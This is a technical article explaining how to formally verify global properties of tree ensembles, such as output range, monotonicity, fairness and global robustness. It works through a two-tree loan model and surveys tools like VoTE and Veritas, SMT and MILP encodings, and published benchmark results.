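# Verifying global properties of tree ensembles: output range, monotonicity, fairness and global robustness

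## Tree ensembles and properties that must hold for every input

A tree ensemble is a machine learning model that sums or averages the outputs of many decision trees. The two common kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Practitioners use both mainly on tabular data, where each row describes a person, a transaction or a building site by a fixed list of features. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, single out the financial sector as a frequent user. Boosted ensembles can already perform remarkably well with 100 trees, each at most five or six tests deep, according to Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*.

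To formally verify a tree ensemble is to prove or disprove mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, rather than testing a sample of inputs. A lender might want a guarantee that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, or that changing the sex on an application never changes the decision. Tree ensembles suit this analysis because, once trained, they only compare input values with constants and add numbers. The analysis is hard because the trees can combine in so many ways.

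### From splits to a score

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a constant, for instance income < 40. An input that passes the test moves to the left child, and any other input moves to the right child. This repeats until the input reaches a leaf, which stores a number called the leaf value. Yes/no features can be tested the same way, and Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) split them at 0.5 in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*.

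An ensemble of M trees sends the input through all of them and adds the leaf values:

f(x) = β₀ + T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_M(x)

Here Tₘ(x) is the value of the leaf that x reaches in tree m, and β₀ is a constant called the base score, which may be zero. The sum f(x) is called the score.

Gradient boosting fits trees one after another, each compensating for the errors of the earlier ones, whereas a random forest trains each tree on a random part of the data and averages the results. This difference in training hardly matters for verification. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) treats both as a sum of trees followed by a post-processing step, which for a forest is division by the number of trees. The classical random forest is an exception. Ahmad and colleagues point out that it combines its trees by what they call max-pooling rather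 than a sum, although the widely used scikit-learn library averages them.

In a boosted classifier with two classes, the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability for the positive class:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The model assigns the positive label when this probability is at least 0.5. Since σ is strictly increasing and σ(0) = 0.5, this happens exactly when the score is at least zero, so a verifier can omit the sigmoid when checking properties of labels. Probability thresholds also convert to score thresholds. For example, a probability of at least 0.9 means a score of at least ln 9, about 2.2. A forest whose leaves hold class proportions needs no sigmoid because the average is already a probability. Subtracting 0.5 from that average gives a score with the same cut-off at zero.

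Small implementation details can invalidate a proof. The boosting library XGBoost stores the base score separately from the trees, and Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, warns that leaving it out shifts every score by a constant. XGBoost also computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers, while many solvers use exact arithmetic, so Kumar rounds all thresholds and inputs to 32 bits before the analysis. Adding up the outputs of a forest's trees and then dividing may round differently from dividing each output first, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani use the same order of operations as the training library.

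### A loan model with two trees

A small loan-scoring ensemble illustrates all of this. Its two features are income, a number from 0 to 100, and group g, which is 0 or 1. The group stands for a protected attribute, a feature such as sex or race on which the decision should not depend. The base score is zero, and the lender approves applicants whose score is at least zero.

Tree 1 uses only income. It gives −2 if income is below 40 and +2 otherwise. Tree 2 uses both features. For incomes below 40, it gives +1 to group 0 and −1 to group 1. For incomes of 40 or more, it gives +0.5 to group 0 and −2.5 to group 1.

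Two leaves in tree 1 and four in tree 2 make eight combinations.

| Tree 1 leaf | Tree 2 leaf | Applicants who reach both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (income < 40) | +1 (income < 40, g = 0) | income < 40, g = 0 | −1 |
| −2 (income < 40) | −1 (income < 40, g = 1) | income < 40, g = 1 | −3 |
| −2 (income < 40) | +0.5 (income ≥ 40, g = 0) | none | |
| −2 (income < 40) | −2.5 (income ≥ 40, g = 1) | none | |
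| +2 (income ≥ 40) | +1 (income < 40, g = 0) | none | |
| +2 (income ≥ 40) | −1 (income < 40, g = 1) | none | |
| +2 (income ≥ 40) | +0.5 (income ≥ 40, g = 0) | income ≥ 40, g = 0 | 2.5 |
| +2 (income ≥ 40) | −2.5 (income ≥ 40, g = 1) | income ≥ 40, g = 1 | −0.5 |

Four combinations are impossible because no income is both below 40 and at least 40. The other four give the scores −1, −3, 2.5 and −0.5, or probabilities of about 0.27, 0.05, 0.92 and 0.38. The lender therefore approves people in group 0 with an income of at least 40 and nobody else.

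### Boxes and output configurations

The path from the root of a tree to a leaf is a list of conditions, each of which bounds a single feature from above or below. Together, these conditions define an axis-aligned region of the input space, called the leaf's box. The box of several leaves, one from each tree, is the intersection of their boxes, which is either another box or empty. Devos and colleagues call a choice of one leaf per tree an output configuration if its box is not empty, meaning that at least one input reaches all the chosen leaves. The loan model has four output configurations.

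Every input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, so the boxes of the output configurations cover the whole input space without overlapping, and all inputs in the same box get the same score. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) states this as a lemma and illustrates it with a loan model that has three trees and the features income, race and age. An applicant with income 500, race code 1 and age 40 reaches leaves worth 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72, which gives a score of 2.27 and a probability of about 0.91. Everyone with an income of at least 300 but below 600, a race code below 2 and an age below 50 is in the same box and gets the same score and probability. The upper bounds are excluded because the tests are strict inequalities, so in the two-tree model above, an income of exactly 40 counts as high.

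So the score takes only finitely many values, even though there are infinitely many inputs. Naik and colleagues reach the same conclusion by collecting all the thresholds that the ensemble uses for each feature and recording which of them lie above a given input's value for that feature. Two inputs with the same record pass and fail the same tests, so they get the same score. Grouping inputs by record divides the input space into a grid of cells. This grid can be finer than the partition into output configurations, because every threshold cuts across the whole input space and not only the branch where a tree uses it. In the two-tree loan model, the two partitions are the same.

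The number of output configurations in a real model depends on how many leaf combinations conflict. With B trees of depth d there can be up to 2^(d·B) combinations. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, counted the feasible ones for small boosted models trained on a California housing data set with eight features. Six trees of depth at most 5 had 62,248 output configurations, seven had 173,826 and eight had 385,214. The upper bound for eight such trees is 2^40, more than a trillion, so conflicts between splits rule out nearly all combinations. The count still more than doubled with each extra tree. *OC-space*, a 2026 paper that treats verification as a search through the set of all output configurations, notes that this set can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble, but that listing it in full is often feasible in practice.

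### Local robustness and global properties

Much of the research on verifying classifiers concerns local robustness, which means that the label stays the same for all inputs within a set distance ε of one given input x₀:

for all x′: ‖x₀ − x′‖ ≤ ε → label(x′) = label(x₀)

Suppose an applicant in group 0 has an income of 70, and the income can vary by up to 10 while the group stays fixed. Every neighbour then has an income between 60 and 80 and a score of 2.5, so the approval is locally robust. This result does not apply to an applicant with an income of 45, who loses the loan if the income drops by 6.

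Researchers usually check the local property on each example in a test set and report the share that pass. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) object in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* that this share is informative only if inputs after deployment follow the same distribution as the test set. In malware and fraud detection the two distributions often differ, and an attacker can pick inputs for which the local property fails.

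A global property is a statement about every input in a specified domain. For the loan model, the domain is every income from 0 to 100 combined with either group. Kumar's models predict lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake. He chose ranges for four site features that contain 7,289 of the 7,291 recorded sites, and he states explicitly that his guarantees do not extend beyond those ranges.

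Global properties come in two forms, which Chen and colleagues write as "for all x, φ(x)" and "for all x and x′, φ(x, x′)". A counterexample to the first form, such as a bound on the score, is a single input, while a counterexample to the second is a pair. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain why dropping the reference point x₀ makes the pair necessary. In a local check, the right label is that of x₀, so running the model once on a neighbour shows whether the neighbour is a counterexample. Without x₀, an output can be wrong only in comparison with another. For example, a score of −0.5 for an applicant in group 1 with an income of 50 is objectionable only because the same income earns 2.5 in group 0.

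*CertiFair* (2022) makes the same distinction between robustness near a given input, which requires searching for one input, and fairness, which requires searching over pairs of inputs. In program analysis, properties that relate several runs of a program are called hyperproperties, and those that relate two runs are called 2-safety properties. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses the second term for global robustness and global fairness. These works are about neural networks, but the definitions involve only inputs and outputs, so they apply unchanged to trees.

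### Four base formulas

Let X be the domain, f the score and label(x) the predicted class.

Output range is the one-input case. For chosen bounds a and b:

for all x in X: a ≤ f(x) ≤ b

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call this property plausibility of range. The loan model satisfies it with a = −3 and b = 2.5 but violates it with b = 2, since anyone in group 0 with an income of 50 scores above 2. The bound often applies only under a condition. For example, one of Kumar's rules is that a site with groundwater deeper than 5 metres should never get a positive score. His unconstrained XGBoost model breaks this rule for a site with groundwater at 5.001 metres, which it gives a score of 0.065, or a predicted probability of 52 per cent.

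Monotonicity in a feature j means that raising this feature, with everything else equal, never lowers the score:

for all x, x′ in X: (xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i ≠ j) → f(x) ≤ f(x′)

For a feature that should lower the score, such as existing debt, the last inequality turns round. The loan model is monotone in income.

Independence from a set S of protected attributes requires equal labels for any two inputs that agree on all other features:

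for all x, x′ in X: (xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i not in S) → label(x) = label(x′)

The loan model fails the condition at every income from 40 upwards, where group 0 gets the loan and group 1 does not. Ahmad and colleagues study the negation of this condition, calling a model sensitive to S if a violating pair exists. Naik and colleagues compare scores instead of labels and look for a gap larger than a chosen tolerance. The choice between labels and scores matters at incomes below 40, where the lender rejects both groups but their scores, −1 and −3, differ by 2. Whether either version should be called fairness is open to dispute, and Ahmad and colleagues note that theirs is one of many competing formulations.

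Global robustness extends the local condition to every possible reference point:

for all x, x′ in X: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → label(x) = label(x′)

Taken literally, global robustness is nearly always false. Two applicants in group 0 with incomes of 39.9 and 40.1 get different decisions, and for any ε > 0, some pair of incomes on either side of 40 differs by less than ε. The same happens in any model whose label changes along a continuous feature, so usable versions relax the condition near the boundary, for instance by considering only predictions above a confidence threshold.

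### Proof by a failed search

A property holds for all inputs exactly when no input violates it. Nearly every method for verifying tree ensembles therefore negates the property and searches for a counterexample, which is an input or a pair of inputs that violates the property. If the search finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the counterexample. If an exhaustive search finds none, the property holds.

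A counterexample to the loan model's monotonicity in income would be two applicants in the same group, A and B, where A earns no more than B but has a higher score. In group 0 the only scores are −1 and 2.5, so A would have to score 2.5 and B −1. Then A's income would be at least 40 and B's below 40, which contradicts the assumption that A earns no more than B. In group 1 the only scores are −3 and −0.5, and the same contradiction follows. No counterexample exists, so monotonicity holds for all of the infinitely many pairs of applicants in the same group.

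A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property given enough time. Checking all output configurations, or all pairs of them for a two-input property, is sound and complete. This takes too long for large ensembles, so verifiers use general-purpose solvers that can rule out many configurations at once.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution, and returns one if so. In Kumar's example, given x₁ + x₂ > 10 and x₁ < 0, it may return x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 12. Trees translate directly into such formulas. Tree 1 of the loan model becomes "if income < 40 then −2 else 2", the score is the sum of these expressions, and the negated property is one more constraint. The other common tool is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimizes a linear function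 under linear constraints while restricting some variables to whole numbers. A variable that is 0 or 1 can record whether the input reaches a particular leaf. According to Ahmad and colleagues, SMT solvers give firm guarantees, but pure optimization often scales better.

All solvers face the same underlying difficulty. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every yes has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known algorithm solves all instances of any of them in polynomial time. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP because the counterexample itself is the certificate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) note in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that checking robustness is NP-complete for ensembles in general, but takes time linear in the size of the model for a single tree. The reverse question,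 whether a property holds, belongs to coNP, the class in which every no has a certificate that can be checked quickly.

Running the model on a data set takes far less computation, but it can only refute a global property, never prove one. In the housing example of Devos, Meert and Davis, the data set has 20,600 rows and each row reaches one output configuration, so testing the eight-tree model on every row leaves at least 364,000 of its 385,214 configurations, about 95 per cent, untested. Testing is even less informative for properties that compare two inputs, since the data may not contain any two applicants who differ only in the protected attribute.

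Testing a model on artificial inputs can still miss violations. Kumar tested the rule that a site more than 2.5 kilometres from the nearest free face (an open edge, such as a riverbank, towards which the ground can slide) should not get a positive score if the shaking is weak. He evaluated his XGBoost model on a uniform grid of 1.6 billion points, with 200 values for each of the four features. About 33 million points met the rule's conditions. The run took 184 seconds and found no violation. The SMT solver found one in 0.19 seconds, at a distance of 2.501 kilometres. The violations fill a region about five metres wide, on ground that slopes by less than 0.05 per cent, and this region lies entirely between neighbouring grid points.

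## Output-range queries: finding the highest and lowest possible score

An output-range query concerns the highest or lowest score that an ensemble can produce. The bound f(x) ≤ b holds for every input exactly when the maximum of f is at most b, so a verifier can settle it by solving an optimization problem:

maximize f(x) over all x in X that satisfy C(x)

C is an optional condition on the input. Minimizing is the same problem with the sign of every leaf value reversed. Without a condition, the loan model has a maximum of 2.5 and a minimum of −3. Under the condition g = 1, the maximum is −0.5, which is below zero, so the lender never approves anyone in group 1. Kumar's rule about deep groundwater is also a conditional query.

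### Adding each tree's largest leaf

The quickest upper bound to compute is the sum of each tree's largest leaf value. In the loan model this is 2 + 1 = 3, but no applicant scores 3, because the two leaves require different incomes. The same calculation with the smallest leaf values gives a lower bound of −4.5, while the true minimum is −3.

The bound is sound because each tree returns one of its own leaf values, which cannot exceed its largest one. Adding these inequalities over all M trees gives

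f(x) ≤ β₀ + max T₁ + max T₂ + … + max T_M

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani prove this formally and point out that the calculation visits each leaf only once. An ensemble of 25 trees of depth 15 has at most 819,200 leaves, but up to 2^375 combinations of leaves.

However, the bound is not complete. Suppose the lender wants to know whether anyone in group 1 can get a loan. The condition g = 1 leaves only the values −1 and −2.5 in tree 2, so the bound is 2 − 1 = 1. Because this is not below zero, the bound can't rule out a loan, even though the true maximum is −0.5.

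A bound on the sum carries over to the final output if the post-processing step preserves order, as division by the number of trees and the sigmoid do. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also treat softmax, which turns the scores of several classes into probabilities that add up to 1, as order-preserving. Softmax does not preserve order in the sense their proof requires. If two classes both score 0, each gets a probability of 0.5, but raising the second score to 1 lowers the first probability to about 0.27. With several classes, it is safer to bound the scores themselves.

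The score of any input is a lower bound on the maximum. A greedy pass through the trees often finds a high-scoring input. *CERBO* (2026), a method for certifying that a rejected applicant could win approval through a limited change, takes the trees in order. In each tree, it picks the best node whose region is compatible with its earlier choices. If the accumulated score is positive, it returns a specific change that leads to approval.

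In the loan model, a greedy pass that starts with tree 1 picks +2 and then +0.5, reaching the true maximum of 2.5. A pass that starts with tree 2 picks +1, can then only reach −2 in tree 1, and ends at −1. A low result therefore doesn't prove that the maximum is low. The certifier in *CERBO* returns "not certified" in such cases, with a note that a suitable change may still exist.

### Enumerating the output configurations

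VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), a tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, goes through all output configurations, which they call equivalence classes. It starts with the whole domain and a sum of zero. The first tree splits the domain into one piece per leaf and adds the leaf's value to that piece's sum. Each later tree splits the pieces further in the same way. If the tests leading to a piece contradict each other, the piece is empty, and VoTE drops it and every combination that would extend it. After the last tree, VoTE applies the post-processing and checks the output against the required range. It stops at the first violation and returns the piece and its output as a counterexample.

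In the loan model, tree 1 splits the domain at an income of 40. In the low-income piece, tree 1 contributes −2 and only two leaves of tree 2 are reachable, so the total score is either −1 or −3. In the high-income piece, tree 1 contributes +2 and the total is either 2.5 or −0.5.

VoTE works depth-first, following one piece through all the trees before starting the next. At each split it enters the side with fewer points first, to find empty pieces early. This ordering made range checks at most 1.2 times faster than always going left or always going right, although it sped up some robustness checks on images by a factor of 12. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) later formally described the algorithm and extended the tool to handle larger problems.

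Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used VoTE to check that every predicted probability lies between 0 and 1. They tested models that predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, using six inputs, and models that recognize handwritten digits from 784 pixels. All the random forests passed within fractions of a second. The forests' leaves hold class proportions between 0 and 1, so the largest-leaf bound is enough to prove this.

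For the boosted models the bound was too loose, and VoTE had to enumerate. All the collision models passed, in the following times:

| Tree depth | 20 trees | 25 trees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 s | 9 s |
| 10 | 260 s | 917 s |
| 15 | 2,910 s | 8,750 s |

The longest run took nearly two and a half hours. Enumeration failed on the boosted digit models. In a separate test with digit models of depth 10, VoTE could list all output configurations for four trees, but with five trees it had not finished when the researchers stopped it after 72 hours. Trees that can split on any of 784 pixels rarely test the same one, so few of their leaves conflict and nearly every combination of leaves is possible.

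None of the boosted models could have failed this check, because softmax always returns values between 0 and 1. The times therefore show how long enumeration takes, but give little indication of how hard it is to verify a range that a model might violate. They also date from 2019, and faster methods have since appeared.

### Bounding before splitting

Enumeration and the largest-leaf bound work better when combined. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani) extends VoTE with a loop that computes a bound for a region before splitting it. The bound is an interval that contains every output the region can produce. The result is Pass if all values in the interval are allowed, Fail if none are, and Unsure otherwise. If the result is Unsure, VoTE splits the region along the leaves of one more tree and computes a new interval for each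 piece. Once VoTE has split on every tree, each piece has exactly one output, so the loop always ends with a definite answer.

Consider again whether anyone in group 1 can get a loan. For the whole group, the score interval runs from −4.5 to 1, so the result is Unsure. Splitting the group at an income of 40 gives two pieces. Below 40, the score is at most −2 − 1 = −3. From 40 upwards, it is at most 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. Both pieces are a Pass, which proves that the lender rejects everyone in group 1. In a larger ensemble, a piece that gets a Pass at this stage would not need to be split further by the remaining trees.

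The published timings for the loop are for local robustness checks. On the collision data, the time to check the whole test set fell from 576 seconds to 5 for 25 boosted trees of depth 15, and from 1,637 seconds to 2 for a forest of the same size. Range queries may not speed up as much, because a robustness check covers a small region around one example, where most leaves are already unreachable, while a range query may cover the entire domain.

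The difficulty of a range query also depends on the limit being checked. For the loan model, the bound of 3 immediately proves that no score exceeds 3, but proving a limit of 2.6 requires a split. Proofs generally need more splitting when the limit is closer to the true maximum.

### Leaves as nodes of a graph

In their 2019 work on robustness, Chen and colleagues turned this into a graph problem. Every leaf of every tree is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so no edge joins them. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair is joined by an edge. In an ensemble of M trees, a clique therefore has at most M nodes, and a clique of that size contains one leaf from each tree.

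An edge guarantees only that some input reaches both of its leaves, but an output configuration needs one input that reaches all M leaves. Axis-aligned boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common point. Other shapes may not, as with the three sides of a triangle, which meet in pairs but have no point common to all three. On each feature, a box is an interval. The interval with the highest lower limit overlaps the one with the lowest upper limit, so some value lies between these two limits and belongs to all the intervals. Choosing such a value for every feature gives an input that lies in every box.

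The cliques with M nodes are therefore exactly the output configurations. If each node's weight is its leaf value, the highest possible score is the total weight of the heaviest such clique plus the base score. The graph of the loan model has six nodes and four edges, and its heaviest connected pair has weights +2 and +0.5. For a query with a condition, the verifier first deletes all leaves that no permitted input reaches. Chen and colleagues designed the method for the neighbourhood of a given example, but they note that it works for any box, so it also covers range queries over the whole domain.

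The graph also yields a limit on the running time. For M trees with at most n leaves each and k features, Chen and colleagues show that an exact answer takes time of the order of

min( n^M, (2Mn)^k )

The second term matters when there are few features. Kumar's earthquake model has four features and 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total. Replacing Mn with the actual number of leaves makes the second term 4,760^4, or about 5 × 10^14. This is still large, but far smaller than the first term, which exceeds 10^150 with up to 32 leaves per tree. With hundreds of features, the second term is also too large to give a useful guarantee.

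For larger models, Chen and colleagues compute upper bounds by merging trees. The largest-leaf bound amounts to assuming that all leaves of different trees overlap. The algorithm improves on it by dividing the trees into small groups, such as pairs, and listing all cliques within each group. Each clique becomes a new node whose box is the intersection of the leaves' boxes and whose value is the sum of their values. Adding the largest value from each group gives a new upper bound, which is at least as tight as the old one because it excludes combinations of leaves that don't overlap within a group. Merging the groups again tightens the bound further, and when only one group remains, the bound is exact. The loan model needs a single merge, which lowers the bound from 3 to 2.5. An ensemble of 100 trees, merged in pairs, needs seven rounds.

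Checking overlaps only between neighbouring trees in the sequence improves the bound with less computation. For each leaf, the algorithm adds the leaf's value to the highest total among the overlapping leaves in the previous tree. The highest total in the last tree is an upper bound, but it may exceed the true maximum because leaves from trees further apart may not overlap.

In tests of local robustness on standard boosted models, merging gave safe distances that averaged 66 to 100 per cent of the exact ones, and ran 3 to 3,163 times faster than an exact MILP solver. Its weakness is that the number of nodes grows from round to round. When Devos and colleagues timed it on ten examples from a data set of forest cover types, two rounds took 0.43 seconds on average and three took 11 seconds, while a run with four rounds exhausted 8 GiB of memory. Merging also gives no input whose score comes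 near the bound until the last round.

### Best-first search

Veritas, the tool that Devos and colleagues introduced, searches the same graph one leaf at a time. Each search state is a list of overlapping leaves, one from each of the first m trees. The search starts with an empty list and extends a state by adding a leaf from the next tree that overlaps all the leaves already in the list. A state with one leaf from each of the M trees is an output configuration.

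Each state s has an estimate of the best score that it can lead to:

estimate(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far, and h(s) is the sum, over the remaining trees, of each tree's largest leaf value among the leaves whose boxes overlap the box of s. Every completion of s must use overlapping leaves, so the estimate is never too low. It can be too high because the leaves it picks from different remaining trees may not overlap each other.

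Veritas keeps a list of open states and always extends the one with the highest estimate. This is the A* algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, applied to maximization. The search ends when the state with the highest estimate is complete. Its estimate is then an actual score, and no other open state can lead to a higher one.

For the loan model with its base score of zero, the search runs as follows:

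| Step | State extended | New states and their estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | empty list: 0 + (2 + 1) = 3 |
| 1 | empty list | (+2): 2 + 0.5 = 2.5; (−2): −2 + 1 = −1 |
| 2 | (+2) | (+2, +0.5): 2.5; (+2, −2.5): −0.5 |

After step 2, the best open state is complete and has a score of 2.5, so the maximum is 2.5. The search never extended the state (−2), because no completion of it can score above −1, and so it built only two of the four output configurations. In the worst case, Veritas still needs exponential time, as merging does.

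Veritas can restrict the search to inputs that meet given conditions. If the conditions limit single features to intervals, it deletes the unreachable leaves before searching. For more complicated conditions, it discards a state as soon as no permitted input can reach all of its chosen leaves. With a small extension, it can also maximize the difference between the scores of two inputs.

On a large ensemble, plain A* may run for a long time without completing any state. Veritas also runs a relaxed search that ranks states by g(s) + ε·h(s), with ε between 0 and 1. Giving less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees favours states that already contain many leaves, so the search reaches complete states sooner. Each complete state provides a concrete input whose score is a lower bound on the maximum. Veritas can then raise ε step by step and continue from the same list of open states.

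Devos and colleagues state that if the relaxed search finds an input with score v, the true maximum is at most v/ε. This is correct if no leaf value is negative, but it can fail otherwise. For group 1 in the loan model with ε = 0.5, the relaxed search finds a score of −0.5, so the formula gives an upper bound of −1, but the true maximum is −0.5. Adding a constant to the leaves of each tree so that none is negative makes the guarantee valid for the shifted score. The upper bounds from the unrelaxed search do not have this problem, and Devos and colleagues prefer them because they usually converge faster.

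### What an interrupted search proves

If Veritas runs out of time, it still returns two numbers. The upper bound U is the highest estimate among the open states. Every output configuration that the search has not yet built extends one of these states, so its score cannot exceed U. The lower bound L is the best score found so far, together with an input that attains it. For a limit b on the score, there are three cases:

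- If b ≥ U, the limit holds for every input.
- If b < L, the limit is false, and the input that scores L is a counterexample.
- If b lies between them, the question remains open.

Suppose the search on the loan model stops before its first step, and a quick test has found that an applicant in group 0 with an income of 50 scores 2.5. Then U = 3 and L = 2.5. This proves that no score exceeds 3 and that some score exceeds 2, but not whether any score exceeds 2.7. The first step would lower U to 2.5 and prove that none does. Questions about labels often need even less precision. To show that a group of applicants never gets a loan, we only need to lower U below zero, without finding the exact maximum.

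Other methods give less information when they stop early. Merging gives an upper bound but no input whose score comes close to it, whereas a greedy pass or a test on data gives only a lower bound. If VoTE stops without finding a violation, the property holds in the boxes it has checked, but any other box could still contain a counterexample.

MILP solvers provide both a lower and an upper bound, but in the robustness tests of Devos and colleagues the two bounds stayed far apart until shortly before the runs ended. Stopping each run as soon as the lower bound reached 80 per cent of the upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes of the 114 hours that the MILP runs took in total.

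### How large a model the search can handle

The 2020 preprint by Devos and colleagues contains the most direct measurements of range queries. In a stress test, they searched for the highest possible output, with no conditions, of boosted ensembles of 50 to 400 trees, with a time limit of 120 seconds. Veritas gave tighter bounds than merging on all four data sets, but in two of the cases on the Allstate insurance claims data it found no lower bound in time.

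They then generated 2,160 random queries for each data set, in which the inputs had to lie within given intervals. In the easiest queries only a tenth of the leaves remained reachable, and in the hardest nearly all did. The trees were 3 to 8 levels deep, and each method had 30 seconds per query. The table gives the share of queries that each method solved exactly, for the smallest and the largest ensembles:

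| Data set | Veritas, 25 trees | Veritas, 200 trees | Merging, 25 trees | Merging, 200 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 100% | 86.7% | 74.2% | 17.5% |
| Covertype (forest cover) | 100% | 46.4% | 42.5% | 8.1% |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 74.7% | 13.6% | 16.4% | 6.7% |
| Allstate (insurance claims) | 85.8% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 5.3% |

Depth mattered as much as the number of trees. On the Allstate data, Veritas solved 68.1 per cent of the queries at depth 3. At depth 8, it solved only 5.0 per cent and merging solved none. The housing data, with only 10 features, were the easiest. But difficulty did not depend only on the number of features, since Higgs, with 33, was harder than Covertype, with 54.

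When Veritas did not reach the exact maximum, its bounds were often still informative. Devos and colleagues measured the gap between the bounds as a fraction of the upper bound. This gap was at most 50 per cent in more than 95 per cent of cases on three of the data sets, and in 69 per cent on Higgs. For merging, the share was between 3 and 11 per cent. This comparison is somewhat unfair to merging, which was never meant to produce lower bounds. The researchers gave it one by adding up the smallest values instead of the largest, but that sum is a bound on the minimum score and so lies far below the maximum. The upper bounds allow a fairer comparison, and Veritas was better in every case. It reached merging's best upper bound sooner than merging did in 98 per cent of cases, or 90 per cent on Higgs.

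The 2021 conference version replaced these experiments with tests of local robustness. For models trained on the Higgs data, an exact MILP solver needed 2,640 seconds per example on average. Veritas took 1.45 seconds and certified 88.1 per cent of the exact distance. It never used more than 150 MiB of memory on any data set. MILP was faster on one of the seven data sets, where a model with 1,000 trees distinguishes handwritten twos from sixes. Devos and colleagues could not explain why.

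Range queries can also reveal what a model has learned. Devos and colleagues trained 100 trees of depth 4 to predict whether a shot in football leads to a goal, and used Veritas to generate 200 shots from outside the penalty area with the highest predicted chances of scoring. Many were directly in front of the goal, as expected, but others were next to the corner flags. The data contained only 11 shots from within 5 metres of the corners, and 8 had gone in. The people who recorded the matches probably labelled a ball from the corner as a shot only if it led to a goal or a save, and otherwise as a pass or a cross.

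*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verifying local robustness took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the data set, and that the time grew exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees. VoTE's probability check therefore succeeded instantly on forests only because the property was trivial, not because forests are easier to verify.

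Another option is to shrink the model before running the query. Devos, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Compressing tree ensembles through Level-wise Optimization and Pruning*, remove whole trees or parts of them and adjust the remaining leaf values so that accuracy hardly changes. Their method often compresses ensembles 10 to 100 times more than competing methods. A proof about the compressed model does not apply to the original, so the lender would have to use the compressed model for its decisions. If a model is small enough that all its output configurations can be listed, a range query only requires finding the highest and lowest scores in the list.

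## Encoding questions about two inputs for a solver

A counterexample to monotonicity, fairness or global robustness is a pair of inputs, so a solver has to search for both inputs at once. The usual construction writes the ensemble into the formula twice, once for an input x and once for an input x′. It then adds constraints that link the two inputs and a condition on the two scores:

trees(x, s) ∧ trees(x′, s′) ∧ link(x, x′) ∧ violation(s, s′)

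The symbol ∧ means "and", and trees(x, s) is true exactly when the ensemble gives x the score s. Any solution of the formula is a counterexample. Only the last two parts depend on the property:

| Property | Link between x and x′ | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in feature j | xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, all other features equal | s > s′ |
| Independence from features S | all features outside S equal | s ≥ 0 and s′ < 0 |
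| Stability in feature j | all features except j equal | s and s′ differ by more than c |
| Global robustness | every feature differs by at most ε | s ≥ 0 and s′ < 0 |

Chen and colleagues built a verifier for security classifiers this way. It keeps the same encoding of the model and adds each property's input and output constraints. The stability property is one of theirs, and it limits how far an attacker can move the score by changing one feature that is easy to fake.

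For independence and global robustness, we can always let x be the approved applicant, because swapping the two inputs doesn't affect the link. Zhao and colleagues can't do this, because they require a minimum confidence for x but not for x′. Their formula therefore allows either applicant to be the approved one.

The second copy doubles the length of the formula but squares the number of cases. The loan model has 4 output configurations, so it has 16 ordered pairs. The eight-tree housing model has 385,214 configurations and about 148 billion ordered pairs.

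The two copies can also come from different models. Ahmad and colleagues describe a query with one input and two ensembles to test whether the ensembles ever label an input differently. A lender could use it to check whether a retrained model ever changes a decision.

### A tree as nested conditions

In an SMT formula, a tree becomes a nested if-then-else term with one condition per internal node. Tree 2 of the loan model, with the group test written as g < 0.5, is:

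T₂ = if income < 40 then (if g < 0.5 then 1 else −1) else (if g < 0.5 then 0.5 else −2.5)

Adding the shorter term for tree 1 gives the score s. The second copy uses income′, g′ and s′. To ask whether the group alone can change the decision, we add three constraints:

income = income′, s ≥ 0, s′ < 0

One solution is an income of 50 for both applicants, with g = 0 and g′ = 1. Their scores are 2.5 and −0.5. To check monotonicity in income, we replace the three constraints with g = g′, income ≤ income′ and s > s′. The solver then reports that no solution exists.

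*Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) expresses the same nesting with "and" and "or". At each node, either the test is true and the formula for the left subtree holds, or the test is false and the formula for the right subtree holds. An earlier encoding in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) lists every path from the root to a leaf separately, which repeats the tests near the root. For a full tree of depth 6, the list contains 64 × 6 = 384 tests, compared with 63 in the nested version.

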